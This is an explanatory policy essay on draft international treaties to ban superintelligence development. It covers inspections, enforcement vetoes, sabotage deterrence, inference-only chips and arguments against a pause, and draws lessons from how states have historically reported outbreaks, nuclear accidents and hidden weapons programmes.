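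Any party could request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about a suspected site, and the agency's own analysis could also prompt one. Both Council members would have to approve the inspection. The host would then have 24 hours to open the site. In the meantime, officials from another party could watch the site and search people and vehicles as they left. The inspected party and the requesting party would both have to accept the inspectors, and the agency would keep lists of approved inspectors to avoid delays.

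Scher and colleagues modelled their inspection procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Their draft instead requires every member to agree before an inspection can go ahead.

The draft also limits challenge inspections to 20 a year in each party's territory. That is probably plenty for Malaysia, but the United States has thousands of data centres, so the Council would need good intelligence to choose the right sites there.

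### From complaint to force

A party that suspects another of a violation would first notify that party, the Council and the head of the agency. Article XI gives the suspected party 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows up to ten days for an explanation, but Scher and colleagues think even five may be too slow.

If the explanation did not settle the matter, the complaining party could take it to the Council, which could seek more evidence or order an inspection. If the Council found a violation, it could require extra monitoring or restrictions, require the violator to give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend protective actions.

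Article XII defines protective actions, which include cyberattacks to sabotage development, the seizure of chips, and military strikes on AI hardware. A party could take them against any state or other actor, inside or outside the treaty, if there was credible evidence that the target was trying, or about to try, to build superintelligence in breach of the ban. Except in emergencies, the party should first try other methods, such as sanctions, visa bans, and an appeal to the UN Security Council.

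The action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and could not be an excuse to take territory or overthrow a government. The attacker would publish a statement of its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it would stop. Other parties would promise not to retaliate, and this promise would bind the target only if it had joined the treaty. A government that joined would therefore be agreeing in advance to tolerate a properly conducted strike on its own data centre.

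The article does not require a party to get permission before attacking. The Council may recommend protective actions, but a party could also act on its own view of the evidence, and the Council would review the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues hope the short deadlines would persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but say no agreement could stop a state from doing what it thinks its security requires. They chose to write the threat down because they think a clear threat deters better, and because a written rule can include limits. Whatever its legal force, the article would at least give other governments some standards for criticising an attack.

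Article XV requires a state to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time it would have to disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or place them under the Council's control, and it would remain subject to protective actions after it left. A state that planned to break out would be reluctant to comply, and Scher and colleagues note that sanctions failed to stop North Korea after it withdrew from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They suggest stronger options that they left out of the draft, such as chips that stop working unless several parties keep renewing their licences.

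### A hidden cluster, day by day

Suppose Brazil has joined the treaty and a company hides 2,000 H100s in a warehouse near São Paulo. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find sites with around 10,000 H100s but are unsure about sites with 1,000, so finding this one may require an informant. At half their peak speed, the chips would perform about 10^18 operations a second. They would pass 10^22 FLOP in under three hours and reach the training threshold of 10^24 FLOP in about eleven and a half days.

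Ideally, a technician would tell the Brazilian police, who could get a warrant and shut the site down the same day. Brazil would then report the run to the agency, add the chips to its register and prosecute the company, leaving little for the other parties to do.

Now suppose the technician distrusts the police and contacts the agency, which passes the information to the United States and China. The United States tells Japan, and Japan complains to Brazil on the day training starts. The timetable below uses optimistic guesses for steps that have no time limit.

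| Step | Time limit in the draft | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Japan notifies Brazil, the Council and the agency's head | None | 0 |
| Brazil acknowledges the complaint | 36 hours | 1.5 |
| Brazil gives an explanation, which Japan rejects | 5 days | 5 |
| The United States and China approve an inspection | None | 7 |
| Brazil opens the warehouse | 24 hours | 8 |
| Inspectors finish and report | None | 10 |
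| The Council finds a violation and orders Brazil to give up the chips | None | 13 |
| If Brazil refuses, parties impose sanctions and appeal to the Security Council | None | Weeks or months later |
| If that fails, a party takes protective action | None | Last resort |

On this timetable, the run would pass the training threshold about a day before the Council ruled. Brazil's explanation would cause much of the delay, and a friendly official might also warn the company about the complaint. The company would then have about a week to move 250 eight-chip servers, which would fit into a few lorries. Japan could do better by asking for an inspection immediately, since the article on inspections does not require a complaint first. If the Council agreed within two days, the inspectors could be inside by day 3.

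Passing 10^24 FLOP would violate the treaty but probably wouldn't be a disaster, because Scher and colleagues deliberately set the limit below the level at which they expect danger. If a dangerous system took 10^27 FLOP, the illustrative figure from the first section, these 2,000 chips would need nearly 32 years to train it. Even if hidden research made training three times more efficient every year, they would need more than three years. That would leave time for sanctions to work, so there would be no good argument for an early airstrike.

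A cluster of 100,000 chips, like the one in the first section, could finish before sanctions had any effect. The draft would be clearer if it tied protective actions to an estimate of the remaining breakout time instead of to words such as "emergencies", which each government could interpret for itself.

### When the suspect is the United States or China

Suppose instead that Chinese satellites find a large new building in Nevada with its own power station. China suspects it holds 100,000 undeclared H100s. The US government replies within five days that the building is for nuclear weapons research and contains no AI chips.

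If China asked to inspect a suspected site in the United States, the United States could block the inspection, because the Council acts only by consensus. It could also block a finding that it had violated the treaty, and all four measures that might follow. The draft has no rule that a member must abstain when it is the suspect. If China appealed to the Security Council, the United States could veto action there too. China could block enforcement in the same ways if the United States accused it of a violation.

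An informant at the site would also be in danger. Article X requires the agency to protect her identity, but also to give the two governments everything it receives, even when one of them is under suspicion. If she contacted the agency, it might have to send her report to the people she was accusing. She would be better off going straight to the Chinese embassy, though her own government might then accuse her of spying.

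China could still monitor the United States by satellite, since the treaty would forbid American interference. Its inspectors at declared American data centres could check whether registered chips were disappearing. They could also refuse to approve any American training run above 10^22 FLOP, which would be a useful way to apply peaceful pressure. But the draft treaty allows less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security, where a government would be most likely to hide a project.

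China could also impose its own sanctions. It could withdraw, but Article XV would require it to disable its clusters or hand them over while the American ones kept running. Or it could attack the United States as a protective action, and the Council could not condemn the attack because China would veto the finding. At that point, the treaty would have done little to restrain either government, and China would be deciding whether to attack another nuclear power based on satellite pictures.

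Scher and colleagues do not claim to have solved this problem. They name secret projects run by member states as one of the two main threats to the treaty, along with countries that stay outside it. They also say that leaders might have to compare the risk that a secret project succeeds with the risk of abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves. They accept the veto partly because a treaty that ignored the two countries' interests would never exist. They also expect each government to trust its own intelligence more than an agency's findings. The United States and the Soviet Union managed several arms control treaties this way, with each side responsible for checking the other's compliance.

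They also suggest that the two countries could fit remote kill switches in each other's clusters as a barrier to withdrawal. The switches would also get around the veto, because neither side would need the other's consent to use them. They would only work on chips that inspectors knew about, so they could shut down a declared data centre that had been seized, but not a secret one in Nevada.

The earlier draft, in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, had voting rules that would have handled this case better. Its council had 15 members: the five permanent members of the Security Council and ten others elected by the parties. A majority could approve an inspection and nobody had a veto, so China would have needed eight votes if every member took part. The United States could still have refused to let inspectors in, but it would have been openly defying the council, whereas the November draft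 allows it to refuse consent legally. The earlier draft's notes acknowledge that states might not accept such a powerful organisation, and suggest a treaty between the United States and China as an alternative that would leave them more autonomy.

One compromise might be to deny each member a vote on inspections of its own territory. With only two members on the Council, each could then order inspections of the other at will, but the limit of 20 a year would prevent the worst harassment. It is hard to say whether either government would accept this. If neither would, other countries should probably not put much trust in the treaty's promise of inspections.

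Other countries would also have to worry about the two governments agreeing with each other. Under Article XIV, the Council can amend the treaty by itself, whereas under the earlier draft any party could block an amendment. The agency can also exempt training runs from the 10^24 FLOP limit if its head, whom the Council appoints, considers them safe. The United States and China could therefore authorise a joint project that would be illegal for anyone else. If Japan or Brazil objected, it could complain to the Council or withdraw from the treaty, which would require giving 12 months' notice and surrendering its chips.

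## Alternatives to treaty duties, and the case against enforcing a ban

Both draft treaties would require governments to do things they may not want to do, such as accusing an ally or prosecuting their own best researchers. People who doubt that governments would comply have suggested making chips that can't train new models, shutting unsafe companies out of foreign markets, or threatening to sabotage a rival's project. Others oppose enforcing a ban at all because they think enforcement itself would be dangerous.

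### Chips that cannot train

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in an interview for Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. For about ten years, factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones.

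An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers called weights. Training changes the weights repeatedly, while inference, which means running the finished model, only reads them. A chip designer can therefore restrict the operations that training needs, or even build one approved model's weights into the circuits so that nobody can change them. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out in *Cómo podría funcionar una pausa en el desarrollo de la IA* that such model-specific chips already exist. Few customers now want a chip tied to a model that will soon be out of date, but a pause on new models would remove that drawback.

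Governments could control production because so few companies can make the parts. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and that nobody could currently build a secret factory for frontier AI chips. But *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that some of the same infrastructure produces phone chips, so inspectors would have to check that production had not switched to AI chips.

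Existing chips are a harder problem. Governments would have to register them, check that nobody was training with them, and retire them as replacements arrived. Fithian expects tax records to help, since American companies report expensive equipment to claim deductions. That seems right for a cloud company but not for a defence ministry, which doesn't pay tax and so has no deductions to claim.

Fithian also thinks cheating would be hard to hide because of its scale. He estimates that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took four to six months to train on more than 100,000 chips, and says that all of China has less hardware than OpenAI. If each of Astra's chips was only as fast as an H100 running at half its peak speed, the run took at least 5 × 10^26 FLOP, or 500 times the limit in both draft treaties. So he is confident partly because he worries only about violators who would advance beyond today's best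 models. The 2,000 chips hidden near São Paulo in the last section would be far too few to do that, but enough to break the treaties' limit.

The number of chips needed would also fall over time. At the threefold annual improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 400 after five years and two after ten. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, because researchers need large computers to test their ideas, and Eichengreen and colleagues accept that the pause's length depends on the rate of progress. But the calculation suggests that controlling chips for a decade would also require controls on research. *The Closing Window* (2026), which sets out a similar plan for tracking chips, proposes restricting research into general AI capabilities and into distributed training, which splits the work between distant computers. According to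 *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

Even so, stopping chip production has a clear advantage over a pause that leaves the factories running. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) shows that if computing power keeps growing during a pause, a state that cheats can more quickly reach the level AI had attained when the pause began, which leaves its rival less time to respond. Suppose a secret run would take eight months on a state's present chips. If the state doubled its stock every year, the same run started two years later would take two months. Stopping production would prevent this speedup, but better algorithms could still shorten the run.

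Eichengreen and colleagues argue, in the English version of their article published by Mint, that governments would keep to the pause because they are in a repeated game, where the gain from cheating once may be smaller than the losses after cooperation ends. For instance, at a 10% discount rate, a government that gains 10 now by cheating but loses 2 every year afterwards is worse off, because the future losses are worth 20 today. This argument is good for trade or ordinary weapons, but weaker if the violator expects superintelligence to bring permanent supremacy, because it would then not expect its rivals to be able to impose losses later.

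The plan would still need all four treaty duties, though they would fall mainly on governments in the supply chain. Suppose a lorry carrying old training chips disappears between a Korean port and a data centre in Vietnam. South Korea would know how many chips left and Vietnam would know how many arrived, so the two governments would have to compare records, report the loss and prosecute the thieves. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that such thefts become more useful as the number of chips needed for a violation falls. Governments could require chips to stop working without a regular licence signal, which would make stolen ones useless, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds that this needs more research and would raise objections about sovereignty.

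If a state openly defied the pause, the others could withhold machines and parts from it. Fithian thinks this would slow even a superpower, but he also thinks imposing a pause on one would be much harder than getting it to agree. His group studied only a plan in which the United States and China both want to pause, if each can verify that the other has paused.

### Access to markets

Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr want to put pressure on companies, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). They propose that influential countries that are not superpowers, such as India, Japan, Brazil and the members of the EU, agree on safety rules and admit only companies that follow them. The companies would have to test their models before release and undergo independent audits.

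Excluding a company that refuses the rules could cost it a lot of revenue, and no court would have to act against an American executive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had more than $11.5 billion in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). If a quarter of that came from the coalition's members, a share chosen only for illustration, exclusion would cost the company about $11.5 billion a year at that rate. Companies might also find it easier to follow the rules everywhere than to build a separate product for the coalition.

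But the coalition would need the companies too. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht calls it unrealistic for middle powers to pursue leverage over AI development, and argues that safety advocates there should work on how their own societies use AI. Events in June 2026 support his view. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency*, an American export-control order required Anthropic to bar foreigners from two of its models. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. If a country threatened to shut out American AI companies, the US government might therefore cut off its access first.

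Some of these countries have better leverage through the supply of hardware. The Netherlands has ASML, Germany has Zeiss, and South Korea has two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory. Together they could threaten to withhold hardware that the United States and China can't easily replace. Their options would be limited, however, because American export rules cover some chip-making equipment built abroad with American technology.

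Market rules are also a poor fit for a ban on training. A company could train a forbidden model, use it only for its own research and never offer it to anyone in Brazil. Losing market access would not deter a government's secret project, which would have no customers. To cover the company, the coalition could close its markets to any developer that had trained a model above 10^24 FLOP anywhere in the world, much as the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer restricted trade with outsiders. But auditors would then need access to data centres in the United States and China, which brings back the problem of inspections.

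To run audits and safety tests, the coalition would mostly need the duty to cooperate. If Japan excluded a company while India admitted it, Japanese customers could probably use its service through an Indian reseller. LaForge and Orr also want shared systems for monitoring and reporting incidents, so members would have to tell each other about dangerous models. Each member would punish companies by closing its own market to them, without extraditing anyone. The plan has no way to act against a state that doesn't depend on those markets.

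This has some political support. In October 2026, Norway and Finland led a joint statement by 20 countries and the EU that called for measures to control frontier models, according to Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026). Britain did not join, although its prime minister had promised to lead work on a global agreement. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, thinks Britain can use its G20 presidency for this but would need the support of the United States and China. LaForge and Orr want the middle powers to bring a common agenda to the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

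### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect rival states to protect themselves with or without a treaty. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), their paper, describes "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction" (MAIM), named after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

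If the United States tried to build superintelligence alone, it might use the technology to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. China would therefore have a strong reason to sabotage the project, and the United States would have the same reason to sabotage a Chinese one. If both governments expect sabotage, neither should try to build superintelligence alone.

The sabotage could begin with spies inside the project quietly damaging a training run. If that failed, a rival could launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply and, at worst, bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make this sequence clear in advance, so that a small attack doesn't lead to a war by accident. They also recommend building data centres far from cities to limit the deaths from a strike.

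The threat of sabotage deters a project only if sabotage is likely to work. Let *q* be the chance that rivals detect the project and stop it, *C* its cost and *G* the gain from finishing. Ignoring other penalties, the project is worth starting if (1 − *q*) × *G* is greater than *C*. If the cost is a fifth of the gain, deterrence requires *q* to be above 0.8, for example a 90% chance of detection and a 90% chance that sabotage then succeeds. If the leader thinks superintelligence is worth a hundred times its cost, *q* has to be above 0.99.

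Critics have focused on how a rival would know when to attack. In a 2025 RAND commentary, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They noted that a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an unmistakable attack, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, on uncertain evidence about what a project might become. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold similarly argued that year that rivals can count buildings and chips, but an important advance in algorithms may leave no outward sign and may come too quickly for anyone to respond. More spying to detect such advances could increase tension.

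David Abecassis, who later co-wrote the treaty draft with Scher, also argued in 2025 that MAIM would need earlier and clearer red lines to deter anyone. Without them, a government could take steps that were each slightly larger than the last, hoping that its rival wouldn't risk a war over any of them. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that deterrence does not need perfect information. They are right, since a government might well hold back for fear of an attack that was only probable. But uncertainty also makes a rival more likely to attack a harmless project.

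MAIM legally requires none of the four duties, since each state relies on its own spies and weapons. It would still be much safer with some voluntary reporting. If China suspected that an American data centre was being used to try to build superintelligence, an honest explanation and a visit by inspectors could prevent an attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also recommends that governments keep AI chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, who might be impossible to deter. This would require domestic police work and some cooperation between countries, much as the hardwired pause would.

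Protective actions under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would use threats similar to those in Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), but with published limits and a promise by other parties not to retaliate. MAIM offers less to a country like Brazil, which would be as exposed to a disaster as any other country but probably couldn't sabotage an American or Chinese project.

### The case against enforcement

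Nora Belrose, an AI researcher, opposed a moratorium in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023). She argued, among other things, that the global government needed to enforce it would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which she considers an existential catastrophe. Matthew Barnett developed the argument in *The Possibility of an Indefinite AI Pause* (2023). He wrote that as computers get cheaper and algorithms improve, a lasting ban would need ever tighter control of hardware and research, and an authority strong enough to impose it on every country.

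Scher and colleagues hope to avoid this by banning restricted research, since watching thousands of researchers is much better than watching everyone who owns a computer. But if the research continued in secret and its results leaked, governments would have to choose between Barnett's ever tighter controls and a ban that no longer worked.

Close monitoring of the companies is easier to defend. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside frontier companies and could read their internal communications and work logs. This would be unpleasant for the staff, but some of the companies have already accepted a milder version. According to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give outside evaluators access like that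 of employees, including offices, badges and company laptops. The civil liberties objection is much stronger for a university mathematician who has never worked for an AI company and has not agreed to any such monitoring.

Investigators would also accuse many innocent people. Suppose they screen 5,000 data centres, five of which hide forbidden training, with a method that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. They would flag four or five guilty sites and about 50 innocent ones, so roughly eleven out of twelve suspicions would be wrong. The drafters' complaint procedure might clear most innocent data centres with a few days' work, but an innocent researcher could lose her job before anyone cleared her. The November draft protects informants but not the people they accuse.

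Another worry is who would gain power, since a ban on new frontier models would protect whoever owned the best models when it began. Gil Luria, an analyst quoted by the Los Angeles Times, thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are now large enough to encourage regulation, shape it and use it to prevent competition. Eichengreen and colleagues concede that a hardwired pause could turn existing developers into privileged monopolists unless governments regulated them.

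Governments could gain even more. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects states to take control of frontier AI because of its real security risks, and fears that trusting governments blindly would lead to a concentration of power that entrenches itself. He favours security measures that also distribute some of the power. He was writing about American policy in general, but his fear applies more strongly to a treaty that gave two governments a veto over everyone's research.

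Scher and colleagues can answer with their argument that the present race could concentrate power even more. This is a strong reply to someone who shares their view of what superintelligence could do, but much less convincing to Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, who calls the doomsday scenarios totally unfounded. It also doesn't address Belrose's fear that the authority would outlast the danger. The parties could make the ban lapse every ten years unless they renewed it, but then one government that wanted to resume the race could refuse to renew it.

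The drafters hope that a clear threat would make force unnecessary. That may be reasonable for a small country with one hidden cluster, but it probably wouldn't reassure anyone worried about war with a suspect that has nuclear weapons.

Some critics add that the ban might not reduce the danger, because computing power left unused during a pause could make progress very fast once the pause ended. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) tests this in a mathematical model that adds up the risk from month to month. A 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the total while the developer waits but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because more computing power gets the developer through the dangerous period sooner. Pausing after about month 13 increases the total. The benefit of an early pause also assumes that risk rises only in proportion to the speed of progress. If risk rises faster,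 the rapid progress after the pause could cancel the benefit.

Some critics of a ban would rely on domestic law instead. Trump argues that American law already bans dangerous technologies and punishes companies for the damage their products cause. The investor David Sacks similarly favours product liability. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses that idea, along with the medical advances a long pause might delay. Liability requires little more than domestic courts that can punish companies. It can work well when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, but it can't compensate anyone after human extinction.

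Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure whether slowing AI would do more good than harm, and oppose creating a regulatory apparatus that somebody is likely to misuse. They would prepare by giving governments more information about automated AI research and developing ways to verify agreements. Companies would have to report to their own governments, but no state would yet have to punish a banned project or act against another country. The notes to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, advise against starting with steps that only keep the option of a shutdown open, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

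The United States could also slow down alone, through domestic law. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six or seven months behind, but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American companies released new models later, Chinese companies would have less to copy, so the gap might not close as quickly as Scher and colleagues assume. However, *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that when the country behind keeps racing, domestic limits can lower the risk of a catastrophe caused by the leader while raising the risk for the world as a whole. The United States would have no duty to report to China if it slowed down alone, but it would need very good intelligence about Chinese developers.

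## Would states detect violations and report them?

Both draft treaties assume that governments will notice violations and report them. No government has had to do this for AI, but most have accepted similar duties for epidemics, nuclear accidents and weapons. They have reported fairly well when the news was going to come out anyway, but have usually tried to keep it secret when they had a chance of succeeding.

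### Outbreaks and nuclear accidents

The closest model is the *International Health Regulations* (2005), which bind almost every country. Article 6 requires a government to assess unusual health events on its territory. If one might become an international emergency, the government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of the assessment. WHO's *Reporting events* explains that officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it is likely to spread abroad, and whether it is likely to lead to restrictions on travel or trade, and must report it if at least two answers are yes. So a government may have to report an outbreak partly because other countries are likely to restrict travel or trade in response.

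The 24 hours start when officials finish their assessment, which may be long after a doctor sees the first patient. A government that wants more time can assess slowly. The November draft by Scher and colleagues sets no deadline for reporting a forbidden training run that a party discovers. A better rule would require a short notice within 24 hours of the first credible evidence and let the full assessment follow.

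Article 9(2) requires a government to tell WHO, "as far as practicable", within 24 hours of receiving evidence of a risk abroad that could spread disease internationally. But the duty applies only if the risk shows up in people, goods or disease-carrying animals that cross a border. Thailand reported such a case in January 2020, when a sick traveller from Wuhan became the first confirmed case of COVID-19 outside China. If Thai spies had learned about the outbreak from a hospital in Wuhan, Article 9(2) would not have required Thailand to report it. An AI treaty with the same wording would cover smuggled chips that customs officers found at a port, but not a satellite picture of a secret data centre.

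China's reporting was a hard test of Article 6. WHO learned of the outbreak on 31 December 2019, when its China office noticed a statement on the website of Wuhan's health commission and its monitoring system picked up a post on ProMED, an online disease-alert service. The Regulations let WHO act on unofficial reports like these and ask the government to verify them. WHO asked on 1 January, and China sent details of 44 cases on 3 January, although the Regulations allow only 24 hours for a first reply. Also on 3 January, police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, a doctor who had warned his colleagues. Chinese laboratories sequenced the virus in the first days of January, but other countries didn't get the sequence until 11 January, when a team in Shanghai published it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the next day.

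This was still much faster than in the SARS epidemic of 2002–03, when China took about three months to tell WHO. The regulations then in force did not cover SARS, so the new duty may have helped. The internet probably helped too, since WHO first heard about COVID-19 from web pages.

Governments also learn from what happens to those who report. South Africa told WHO about the Omicron variant on 24 November 2021, and within two days Britain and others began suspending flights from southern Africa. A moratorium could avoid this mistake by promising not to sanction a party for a private company's violation if the party promptly reports and stops it, but neither draft does so.

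Some governments fail to report because they don't know what is happening. According to the encyclopedia article *International Health Regulations*, seven major reviews of the West African Ebola epidemic identified poor compliance with the Regulations as a major reason for the slow response, and agreed that countries did not assess their own capabilities well enough. Health ministries at least have doctors, but many parties to an AI treaty would have no officials who could tell a training run from any other use of a data centre, so the treaty agency would have to train some.

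Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded on 26 April 1986, and the Soviet Union said nothing publicly until the evening of the 28th, after a radiation alarm had gone off that morning at a Swedish power station more than 1,000 kilometres away. Governments adopted a convention on early notification five months later. According to the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*, a state must report the time, place and nature of an accident that could send a significant release of radiation across a border. Reporting is mandatory for accidents at listed civilian and military facilities, including all reactors, and optional for other accidents. The list leaves out nuclear weapons, and defence ministries would probably ask for the same kind of omission if governments negotiated a similar list for AI.

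Even a narrow duty to report nuclear accidents can fail. In the autumn of 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia reprocesses nuclear fuel at Mayak, but Russia denied any accident there and no other country admitted to one. Russia could also have argued that it owed no report, because the levels abroad were too low to matter for safety. Other countries did at least know that something had happened. A training run releases nothing that such stations would detect. Other states might discover a finished model when somebody used it, but by then the violation would have succeeded.

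### Hidden nuclear and biological programmes

Iraq joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly inspected its declared nuclear material and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was secretly enriching uranium, and did some of the work at the site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they did not enter. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, an Iraqi engineer told American officials about the programme, and satellites tracked the equipment as Iraqi crews moved it around the country. The Security Council had by then given inspectors much wider powers, and that June they caught up with a convoy and photographed it while guards fired over their heads.

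Inspectors exposed much of Iraq's biological weapons programme by checking foreign suppliers' records. These showed that Iraq had imported far more growth medium, the food for bacteria, than its hospitals could have used, and many tonnes were missing. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents in bulk, but denied putting them into weapons. It admitted filling bombs and missile warheads only the next month, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Checking suppliers' records could also work for AI chips, because there are few manufacturers and they keep records of what they sell.

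In North Korea, inspectors found more of the evidence themselves. In 1992 the government said it had separated plutonium only once, producing about 90 grams. The IAEA's inspectors wiped the equipment with cloths, and laboratories could tell from radioactive decay in the samples that North Korea had separated plutonium several times. American satellite pictures then showed two places where it seemed to have hidden the waste. In February 1993 the IAEA showed the pictures to its board and demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and announced in March that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

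In August 2002 an exile group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, named two secret nuclear sites in Iran, including a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Many analysts suspect that a foreign intelligence service gave it the information. Inspectors got into Natanz the following February and later found particles of enriched uranium that Iran had not declared. Iran could defend keeping the building itself secret, because its agreement with the IAEA did not require it to declare a new plant until 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. An AI treaty could leave the same gap if it required parties to declare chips only once they were running.

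Inspectors were very good at proving a violation once somebody had told them where to look, and at catching lies about sites they could already enter, but they rarely found a secret site without help. This record also overstates everyone's success at detection, because it includes only the programmes that somebody eventually found.

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a state can hide a large violation. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, and then greatly expanded its programme. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly accused the Soviet Union of a violation in 1980, but some respected American scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible, and the dispute lasted until President Yeltsin admitted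 in 1992 that the military had been responsible. Two local pathologists had secretly kept tissue samples that helped to prove it.

The rest of the programme came to light mainly through Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, who defected to Britain in 1989. By then the programme had employed tens of thousands of people. Britain and the United States believed Pasechnik, but they pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private and never used their right under the convention to complain to the Security Council, because they did not want to endanger their other business with him.

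### The inspection that nobody asked for

The Chemical Weapons Convention was supposed to fix this. It has a permanent inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and any party can demand a challenge inspection at short notice anywhere in another party's territory. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) notes that an accused state can block an inspection only if three-quarters of the Executive Council votes to stop it.

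The rule is untested. OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2022) records that no party had requested a challenge inspection in the 25 years since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. In the early years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of violations but did not request an inspection. After a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one of the targets.

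A request is a public accusation that can easily backfire. If the suspect moves the evidence in time, the inspectors will find nothing and the accuser will look dishonest. The accused state may also demand an inspection in return. Governments have therefore preferred methods that commit them to less. In November 2026 Britain told the convention's annual conference that Russia was using riot control agents against Ukrainian troops, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*. Britain relied on a report by Ukraine, whose methods the OPCW had endorsed, and called for the OPCW to identify those responsible. It also called on the Sudanese government to investigate reports of chemical attacks in Sudan and share its findings.

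Any UN member can also ask the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged chemical or biological attack, which is easier than accusing a named government. The National Defense University notes that the last chemical case was in 2013, when Syria, not yet a party to the Chemical Weapons Convention, made the request itself. But these investigations cover the use of weapons, and a secret training run would not leave victims or soil samples for investigators to examine, as an attack does.

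Inspectors verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. They doubted for years that the declaration was complete, but they could not find what was missing. President Assad fell in December 2024. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*, inspectors confirmed the discovery of dozens of hidden chemical munitions in May 2026, and the new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council* reports that 42 munitions were destroyed that August.

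Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention have also neglected the small preparations that a fast inspection would need. The OPCW reported that, as of May 2022, 111 of them had provided no information about the radio frequencies inspectors could use, and 27 had given no usable answer about visas. The draft AI treaty would require a host to open a suspected site within 24 hours, but that would not help inspectors who were still waiting for visas.

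However, the convention's procedures have been useful. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, finds that the organisation successfully handled a range of cases in which parties had fallen short, using informal questions, technical help and deadlines. The system worked well until the attacks in Syria and in the English city of Salisbury divided its members. A moratorium would have many similar cases, such as a chip register submitted late or a university that misunderstood the limits, and governments would probably report and settle those.

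The lack of requests is probably also due in part to the threat of inspection deterring violations. But deterrence can't explain why countries that publicly accused others of violations did not ask to see the evidence.

### Why governments keep quiet

A government that is breaking a treaty will not report itself, so a treaty needs other sources of information. The International Health Regulations handle this quite well. WHO can ask a government about rumours and, if the government refuses to cooperate, share what it knows with other countries when the risk justifies it. The draft by Scher and colleagues relies on informants and on other parties' satellites and spies, while Miotti's draft has no agency ready to question a government.

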